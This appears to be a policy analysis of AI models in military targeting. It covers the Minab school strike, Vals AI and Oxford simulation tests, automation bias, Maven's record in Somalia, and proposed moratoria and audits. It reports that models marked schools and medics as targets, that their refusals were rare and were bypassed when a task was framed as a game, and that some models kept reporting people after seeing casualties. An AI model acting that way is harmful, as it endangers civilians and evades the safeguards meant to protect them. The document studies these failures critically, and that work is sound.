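Sukhareva (2026) reports a similar experiment in *Did AI Misidentify the Minab School?*, published on 7 March. She writes in her summary that Claude would "convincingly identify the school as a primary target" from satellite imagery. Only paying subscribers can read the description of the experiment, which makes it hard for others to check or repeat. Her public argument relies more on the pace of the war. American forces struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, from a list that she believes analysts had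 built months in advance. She argues that armed forces use automated systems to keep so many records up to date, so an AI system could plausibly have misclassified the school because of old data. Bloomberg's later account of an outdated label partly supports her argument but doesn't rely on her experiment.

Drinkall's study, from the Oxford Internet Institute, is much more systematic. Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, acted as countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing military actions over many turns. Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian targets and scored each strike by the harm it would do to noncombatants. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also chose strikes that would do more harm as a crisis went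 on, with the average harm score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

| Test | Models | What they had to do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 Plus | Describe an image and look for military or police activity | One image, one reported answer per model |
| Sukhareva | Claude | Assess the school from satellite imagery | Not in the public summary |
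| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, LLaMA 3.1 | Choose military actions for a country | 90 simulations |
| Vals AI, Minab | 14 models in the study as a whole | Mark and rank targets in images | 32 trials per model in each condition |

Drinkall's models worked through a crisis over many turns and decided on strikes themselves. The Vals models never had to make that decision, and Maven's users reportedly get a list and decide for themselves. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, and presents the study as a way of comparing models before anyone deploys them. The large gap between LLaMA and Gemini supports that use, because it suggests that an armed force's choice of model could affect how many civilian targets the model suggests.

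Newer models have replaced all of those that Penn and Drinkall used. GPT-4o was already old at the time of the Iran war, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The old percentages therefore don't measure how current models perform. Newer models may still have the problem, since Opus 5.5 marked the school far more often than Opus 4.6 did.

### Which conclusions hold for military use

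Armed forces and the governments that supply them should not count on a model's refusals to keep unlawful targets off a list. The contracts and the Pentagon's memorandum support this more strongly than the Vals tests do, but the tests also showed that refusals were rare to begin with and easy to get around.

It is also fair to infer that a current general model can mark a school beside a barracks as a target even when the picture shows that it is a school. Running the model on a classified network would not by itself correct this error. Any force that lets such a model interpret images has good reason to measure the error first. It cannot assume that the rate Vals AI found applies to its own system, because the military version might have different instructions, extra data and a vision model checking the same picture.

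Claims about particular military systems need more evidence. The Pentagon's inquiry might establish whether Claude handled the record of the Minab school, if the published version distinguishes Claude from the rest of Maven. Someone would also have to disclose whether the models that OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI supply for classified work were trained differently from the public ones, and how often the supplied models refuse requests.

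Some of this testing may already be on its way. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Axios that the government should also modernise how it tests and verifies AI before deployment. Neither measure would help outsiders much if the results stayed secret.

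Van Roo proposes several tests, and the one most relevant to Minab checks whether a model detects outdated information. A tester could give the model a ten-year-old record that labels a building as a barracks and a recent picture of children in its playground, then count how often the model flags the conflict. The test would also need correctly labelled barracks, because a model that flags every record would be useless to an officer. Vals AI could run this test on public models within weeks, but only the Pentagon and its suppliers can run it on Maven.

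## What commentators say about human approval and limits on AI targeting

By early December 2026, no military officer, lawyer or outside AI-safety researcher appears to have published a detailed response to the Vals report. Wilkins, a journalist, made the most sweeping judgement, concluding that the usual guardrails fail when a task is framed as a game. According to Vals AI, Jaff and Ozerov found the lack of guardrails surprising but left readers to judge whether the existing ones are appropriate.

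Before the Vals report came out, specialists had spent much of 2026 arguing about whether AI may propose targets as long as a person approves each strike. The war in Iran and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon prompted the debate. Several of the specialists' arguments depend on the kind of error that Vals AI found.

### What an approving officer could catch

Vals AI's tests had no human reviewer, so they don't show how many of the models' mistakes a person would have stopped. The number probably depends on the task. An officer who sees a box around an ambulance in a drone picture can easily reject the target. At Minab, an officer would have had to notice a playground or a dividing fence in a satellite image, or know the town.

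The survey flight would have given an officer much less information. An officer who knew only that a human was below would have to open the picture and identify the person themselves to tell a soldier from a medic. Approval would then be a real safeguard, but the model would have saved hardly any work, and officers at a busy headquarters would be tempted to skip checking the picture.

Approval also works only if the officer wants to spare civilians. A militia commander may approve every strike and still attack a hospital. Approval doesn't help with labelled training data either, because a drone using a program trained on that data may not need anyone's permission to strike.

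Drones of that sort have already killed people. In September, Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, described a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July in which the drones flew beyond their operators' control, guided by software trained to find fuel canisters. One went off course and killed three civilians running for shelter. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, published four days before the Vals report, mentions an earlier case near Bakhmut, where ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. He argues that international law governs human decisions, so it fits such weapons badly, and that new rules must cover more than what any individual intended. A rule requiring approval of each strike would forbid these weapons outright, a much larger demand than adding a check to an existing procedure.

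### Khlaaf's argument about unreliable models

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon is too unreliable for a decision-support system as well. Khlaaf made this argument, also before the Vals report, in a comment on Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon.

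Khlaaf starts from Anthropic's own admission that its models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. She writes that in practice, a decision-support system often differs from such a weapon only in having a person approve its suggestions. People tend to defer to a machine's suggestions, a tendency researchers call automation bias. If the person mostly agrees with the machine, the errors that made the model unfit for autonomous weapons will still reach the target list. Khlaaf concludes that it is inconsistent for Anthropic to rule out autonomous weapons while selling its models for decision support. She adds that the same reasoning applies to the drone-swarm technology for which the company has made proposals.

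Khlaaf expects errors to be frequent. She writes that generative models produce false information, are often only about 50% accurate, and perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, which are common in war. The 50% figure is weak evidence because accuracy varies greatly by task and she doesn't tie the figure to targeting. Claude Opus 5.5's record on the Minab school supports her point better, although it comes from one site.

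Unreliability alone doesn't support Khlaaf's conclusion, which also depends on how many errors human reviewers catch. Neither her comment nor the Vals report measures that. In a hypothetical case, a model proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If nobody checks them, the force attacks 100 wrong places. If reviewers catch 90 of the errors, it attacks ten, and the distinction that Khlaaf calls superficial would matter a great deal. If they catch only ten, it attacks 90, and she would be right in practice.

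There is good reason to fear that human review is weak when an army is in a hurry. In *Testing the Limits*, an August article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. They also write that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Critics at a Washington hearing in September made the same complaint about pace, Oliverio (2026) reported in the Military Times article *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. According to Bloomberg's account of the Minab strike, some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

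This worry extends beyond opponents of military AI. Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, similarly argues that armed forces can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement on paper while automation bias, incentives and opaque software undermine it.

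More time would help, but perhaps not enough. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, points out that officers often can't see when an output is unreliable because of incomplete data or faulty inference. An officer then applies the law conscientiously to a description of the situation that may be wrong. The briefing adds that a force must take all feasible precautions, and can't use lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method that leaves no time for them.

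### The case for AI with human review

Defence officials and suppliers reply that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. Shoker and Dorsey, who doubt this, report the most specific official claim. In its annual report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon says that the centre developed a layer of information about civilians for Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% during an Army exercise. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has stressed that people remain involved. According to a summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), he describes analysts asking a language model specific questions about intelligence already collected, then reviewing its answers.

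In the most persuasive version of this reply, AI checks people's work rather than the reverse. Another summary by Rosa Del Mar mentions a suggestion that AI could audit targeting plans for protected sites nearby. Such a program might have made up for others missing the analyst's note about Minab. It could compare every entry on a target list with recent images and records of schools and hospitals, and it would check the last entry of the day as carefully as the first.

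Mistakes in this job cost less than mistakes in proposing targets. If the program wrongly flags a barracks as a school, an officer loses some time. If it overlooks a school, the force is no worse off than without the program, provided that nobody treats the missing flag as clearance. A model could therefore be too unreliable to propose targets and still be worth having as a check, which Khlaaf's argument doesn't allow for. (Vals AI asked models to find targets, not schools, so its results don't settle how well they would do this.)

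Automation bias is a risk in this use too. If officers working alone catch 60 of 100 wrong targets, and a program catches half of those they miss, the number that gets through falls from 40 to 20. But if the officers start to rely on the program and catch only 10 themselves, 45 get through, more than without the program. These numbers are again invented, but they show why an accurate program isn't enough to establish that the whole procedure is safer.

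The Pentagon's 97% figure measures only time saved, and Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified it. They suspect that the tools for protecting civilians are coming under the same pressure for speed as the rest of targeting. They also cite Pentagon figures showing that the centre's staff fell from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. Their strongest legal argument is that if AI really makes extra precautions feasible, the law may expect an army that has it to take them. A force that used AI for speed but neglected the checks would then be harder to defend than one without the technology.

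### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the journalist Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence of AI's effect in past strikes, examining early use of Project Maven for The Intercept in collaboration with Airwars. The investigation was published on 18 November, the day after the Vals report, but isn't a response to it. His version for Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, says Maven was introduced in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where US special forces were stationed. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

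Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures from the Intercept article. The third row and last column of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after | After divided by before |
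|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the rise in deaths went with the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 or so reflect a higher toll per strike, but the numbers are small enough for chance to matter. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 32. If the risk per strike hadn't changed, a gap that large would still occur roughly one time in four.

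It is even harder to blame the software, because any of several other changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without it. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so the rise in strikes may mean that it worked as intended, but the new rules could explain the rise equally well.

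The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi couldn't compare assisted strikes with others. The Intercept article calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role from enough cases. It therefore reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair answer to anyone who claims it did. But the same difficulty in separating causes would also have hidden a modest improvement, so the comparison can't show that Maven made things worse.

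The technology also differed, since the Maven of 2017 used object detectors, not a language model. According to Manson's book, its first models detected objects less than 30% of the time, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

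One strike in Syria is more instructive than the totals for the argument about human approval. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men driving home from work at an olive press. Their friend Barakat, who was with them, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

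If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle, and the person who approved the attack either misjudged who was inside or accepted a risk that turned out badly. A better detector wouldn't have prevented this. A rule requiring a commander's approval didn't prevent it either, because the commander had approved the attack.

Such details rarely become public. Airwars describes one exception: a US Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Testing that statement would require a list of the strikes Maven assisted and a record of who died in each. The Pentagon holds the part of this information that outsiders can't reconstruct.

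### Limits on armies and limits on models

Commentators have proposed different remedies, partly because they worry about different users. Vals AI asks developers for new safeguards and for alignment training against this kind of misuse. Of the main proposals, only this one would do much to hinder a militia with an ordinary commercial account. It could also address the game framing and the models' tendency to keep reporting people after seeing casualties. Vals AI considers the work urgent because models are quickly getting better at robotics and at interpreting images.

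Training a model to refuse doesn't make it better at recognising a school, and the training may not carry over to military versions. Fujimoto (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argued in June that current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will reliably limit risks in military settings. Broad refusal training could even do some harm, because a model that declines anything to do with targets might also decline to search a target list for schools.

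In June, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called on governments to adopt an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. States would have to meet several conditions before lifting it, including ensuring that the systems use reliable data, that people can understand and trace the results, and that the speed and number of decisions don't exceed what users can think through.

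The moratorium is the most direct answer to the error at Minab. A force that observed it wouldn't build its target list from a model's suggestions, so a model's tendency to mark the school would matter much less. The moratorium wouldn't stop a militia or change how Claude or GPT-6 Astra answers the public. Its effect also depends on what counts as a "basis" for a decision. If the word covers a program that only removes protected sites from a list people have drawn up, the moratorium would rule out one of the more promising uses of AI along with the dangerous ones.

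Human Rights Watch treats autonomous weapons as a separate issue and wants a binding treaty on them. States were discussing one in Geneva the week Vals AI published its findings. More than 100 of them wanted new law, but the conference needs consensus among its 128 parties. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the talks broke down before dawn on 21 November. The conference settled for a mandate to work out an instrument that might not be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

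The Intercept explained during the conference that even the treaty most states wanted would not have restricted Maven, because the UN definition doesn't cover systems that only select targets. The definition also doesn't cover most of what Vals AI measured.

Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a specialist in international law, want governments to test the whole system around a model, including the data, screens, operators, command structure and the pace at which suggestions become decisions. States would have to prove before deployment that people can still exercise the judgement the law requires, and independent auditors would examine both the software and how people use it. Shoker and Dorsey note that the AI companies' standard safety tests leave out international law and military decision support. Vals AI has since begun to cover these areas, but it tests only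 the models.

Their proposal would provide the number that Khlaaf's argument lacks. Testers could plant schools and clinics in a list of simulated targets, have officers review it at 30 entries an hour and then at 80, and count how many protected sites remain on the list each time. A second group working without AI would show whether the software had helped. The test would catch both a model that marks schools as targets and reviewers who approve them. It wouldn't help with armed groups, which won't submit to an audit. A realistic exercise is also expensive, so an army might run it once and then keep updating the model without testing it again.

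In Britain, Action on Armed Violence has focused on what happens after a strike. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, published on 13 November, criticises British plans over human control and civilian casualties, and faults the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. The army is also interested in faster targeting. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tested in Estonia in 2025 and that its promoters said could cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes.

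Better casualty records would help an army discover that its system keeps making the same mistake, which is impossible if nobody counts the dead. They would not have stopped any model in the Vals tests from marking a medic, and they would come too late for the people in the first wrong strike. The records would also have to note whether AI had proposed the target, or Britain would have the same kind of data that left the Somalia comparison unresolved.

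On 1 July, Hudson (2026) complained in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. He writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. In Vals AI's survey flight, most models detected the casualties and continued. Hudson's rule would place the duty to stop on the armed force. The rule's effect would depend on who decides that the harm was grave, and how quickly. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab strike almost eight months later.
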